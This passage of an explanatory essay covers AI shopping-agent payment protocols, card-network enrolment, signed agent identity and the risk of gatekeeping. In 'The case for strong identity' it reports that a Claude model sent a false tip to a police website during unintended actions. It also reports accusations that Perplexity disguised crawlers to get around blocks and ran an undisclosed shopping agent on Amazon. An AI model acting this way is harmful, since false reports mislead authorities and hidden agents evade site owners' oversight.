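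The first version of AP2 concentrated on cards, and its designers planned to add bank transfers such as Pix and UPI. Google also worked with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on an extension for stablecoins, digital currencies whose value follows the dollar or another ordinary currency. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google launched in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart, Target and other retailers, covers the rest of a purchase, such as finding products, checking out and handling orders. The shop publishes what its systems can do and which payment methods it accepts, and the agent picks a method that both sides support. UCP can use AP2's mandates. The shop remains the legal seller and keeps its relationship with the customer.

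Visa and Mastercard began by requiring agents to enrol. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from April 2025, registers and verifies agents before they can pay, and issues each a token tied to that agent and that customer. Visa announced a similar programme the same week. In October 2025 it added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it built with Cloudflare on Web Bot Auth. An approved agent signs its requests, and the shop checks the signatures against Visa's directory of keys. Web Bot Auth lets any operator publish its own key, but the Trusted Agent Protocol admits only operators in Visa's directory.

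| | Whose approval the agent needs | Ways to pay |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Each participant's, at first through curated lists | Cards first, stablecoins through an extension, bank transfers planned |
| UCP | The shop's, and that of the AI service where the purchase takes place | Any method that the shop and the agent both support |
| Visa's programme | Visa's | Visa cards, through tokens |
| Mastercard's programme | Mastercard's | Mastercard cards, through tokens |

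An open standard can still lead to a single provider in practice. When Google introduced UCP, purchases inside its own AI search used Google Pay, and Google planned to add PayPal. A small shop could accept any payment method on its own site but would still have to accept Google's choice for purchases made in Google's AI search.

Agent tokens help Omar because his bank can cancel the agent's token without replacing his card. But a network that issues every token for a company's agents can also cancel them all at once.

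### Which precedent fits which control point

| Possible control point | Nearest precedent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names in cards and identifiers | The DNS root | Agents use the existing root, so no new organisation gains control of names |
| The default discovery service | The root server addresses preset in DNS software | Services may give different answers, and an agent can combine several |
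| Firms that check signed requests | Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook.com as receivers of mail | The shop is the firm's customer and can change the settings or check requests itself |
| Enrolment of agents by card networks | Card network membership and tokens | Shops can already sell to agents that pay in other ways |

The email precedent is the most worrying of these because it required no decision by anyone outside a few companies. Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. If it blocked unknown agents by default, Omar's agent could fail at thousands of shops whose owners had never considered whether to block it. A shop owner can change a setting more easily than a Gmail user can change how Google treats mail from strangers, but the earlier evidence on HTTPS suggests that small sites mostly keep the settings their host chooses.

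Cloudflare has already used two of the powers in the table of Omar's purchase, to charge and to revoke. In July 2025 it began testing a system that charges AI crawlers on behalf of websites. In August it took Perplexity, an AI search company, off its list of verified bots and accused it of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own. Signed requests would have helped to settle who was right, but Cloudflare would still have controlled the list.

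The card networks moved American shops to chip cards by making shops without chip readers liable for fraud. An obvious next step would be to use liability the same way with agents, protecting shops from disputed agent orders only if the agent is enrolled. Shops would then have a reason to turn other agents away, even if no rule required it. The networks also already require shops to accept any phone wallet that holds one of their cards. If they extended that principle to agents, a shop could not refuse an agent that Visa had approved.

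But agents could also weaken the card networks, which depend on customers not caring what their cards cost the shop. Suppose Omar is buying a $50 kettle. His premium card costs the shop 2.4 percent, or $1.20, while a bank transfer costs 11 cents at 0.22 percent, the average for Brazil's Pix. The shop could offer him 80 cents off for a transfer and still keep 29 cents of the saving. If his card pays 1 percent in rewards, or 50 cents, the transfer leaves him 30 cents better off. Few people would bother to compare payment methods for 30 cents, but an agent can do it for every purchase. This requires a cheap alternative to cards, which Brazil and India have and the United States mostly lacks, and an agent whose maker has no stake in which method it picks.

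### The case for strong identity

Incidents in 2026 showed how hard it can be to connect an agent's actions to somebody responsible. In October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

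A signature on that request would have given the police a company to contact on the first day, but only if the model's software signed its requests and somebody at the police site checked. The police system had marked the tip as spam, and the time Anthropic took to notice its own model's behaviour added to the delay. Identity makes tracing possible, but operators still need to keep records and read them.

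SpruceID (2026), which sells identity software, told NIST that an agent's identity should include the organisation that owns it, what it may do and a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. This would be most useful when an agent buys something. If Omar's agent orders ten kettles instead of one, the shop needs to know whom to bill, and Omar needs to show what he permitted. Two industry coalitions similarly warn that trust in agent commerce will erode without strong accountability (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). SpruceID and the coalitions' members stand to sell such systems, but a shop would have good reason to agree with them.

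### The case against

A permanent identifier makes an agent easier to hold to account, but also easier to track. Web Bot Auth does not offer anonymous authentication, so its effect on privacy depends on who signs the requests. If a large AI company signs for a million users with one address, the shop learns only which company's agent is calling. If Omar runs his own agent under his own address, every shop that sees the address can recognise him, and a firm that checks signatures for many shops can assemble a list of his purchases. People who run their own agents would therefore give up the most privacy. If every request included a chain of delegation naming the user, the large company's users would be identifiable too.

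Small developers face the same problem as independent mail operators. Publishing a key is nearly free, but a new address has no track record, and a site that admits only agents on an approved list will refuse it. The IETF group's draft charter called for members to watch for barriers to new bot clients and to avoid introducing new "choke points" around the identity of such software. The protocol meets this goal because nobody has to approve a key. But Meunier and Major leave each site to decide whom to trust, and choke points could form there.

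Shops may also want agents to identify themselves so that they can refuse competitors' agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose shopping agent used customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself as an agent. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself and to respect Amazon's decision on whether to admit it. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a user should have the same access as the user, and that Amazon wanted to keep showing shoppers advertisements. Amazon's objection to the disguise and Perplexity's objection to Amazon's motive are both fair. Once agents identify themselves, a shop can exclude one because it is dangerous or because it is good at finding lower prices elsewhere, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason applied.

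On balance, it makes sense to ask for strong proof of identity when an agent spends money or changes something, and for little or none when it reads a public page. The risk is that firms will apply the same check to everything because that is simpler to run.

### Designs that keep exit possible

Several independent issuers would limit the damage that any one can do. Suppose two issuers each wrongly cut off 1 in 100 agents a year, independently of each other. An agent enrolled with both would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing both credentials in a year. Most of this benefit would disappear if the issuers shared a blocklist. The Web Bot Auth draft already allows a request to carry more than one signature. Having several issuers also lets criminals seek out the laxest one, as they could with careless certificate authorities, so somebody has to police the issuers.

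Portable identifiers let an agent keep its name and track record when it changes supplier. An agent whose identity sits on its operator's own domain can move to a new host, and under Web Bot Auth it can replace its keys without losing its history, because sites recognise the address rather than the key. Alice's agent cannot move so easily because its name is under Hugging Face's domain. Portability requires a yearly fee and some work. It also creates a security risk, because a criminal who buys an expired domain with a good reputation could inherit the trust that went with it.

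Appeals would help most where access depends on a private list. Under a useful procedure, an operator would learn that it had been refused and by whom, get a deadline for an answer, and be able to request a review by someone who did not make the decision. Large mailbox providers have mostly avoided this, partly because explanations help spammers. A payment network deals with far fewer agent operators than Gmail does senders, so it could review each case properly.

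Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do, which is why a NIST paper favours them, but they also give the issuer more power over the agent. An agent whose credential lasts one hour has to renew it 8,760 times a year, and the issuer can cut it off by refusing once, without publishing a revocation. A credential that lasts a year gives the agent more time to find another issuer, but it also gives a thief more time to use it. Designers could reduce the problem by combining a long-lived identifier that the operator owns with short-lived permissions for each purchase. SpruceID recommends a similar separation between persistent identity and temporary capabilities.

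The other kind of expiry date applies to the arrangement itself. An approved list, an enrolment requirement or a company's role as default discovery service could lapse after three years unless the people it affects agree to renew it. Whoever wants to keep the control point would then have to justify it, as happened when the IANA contract reached its end date in 2016. Expiry dates would also create uncertainty for shops that had built their systems around the arrangement, and renewal could easily become a formality if the company that benefits also runs the vote.
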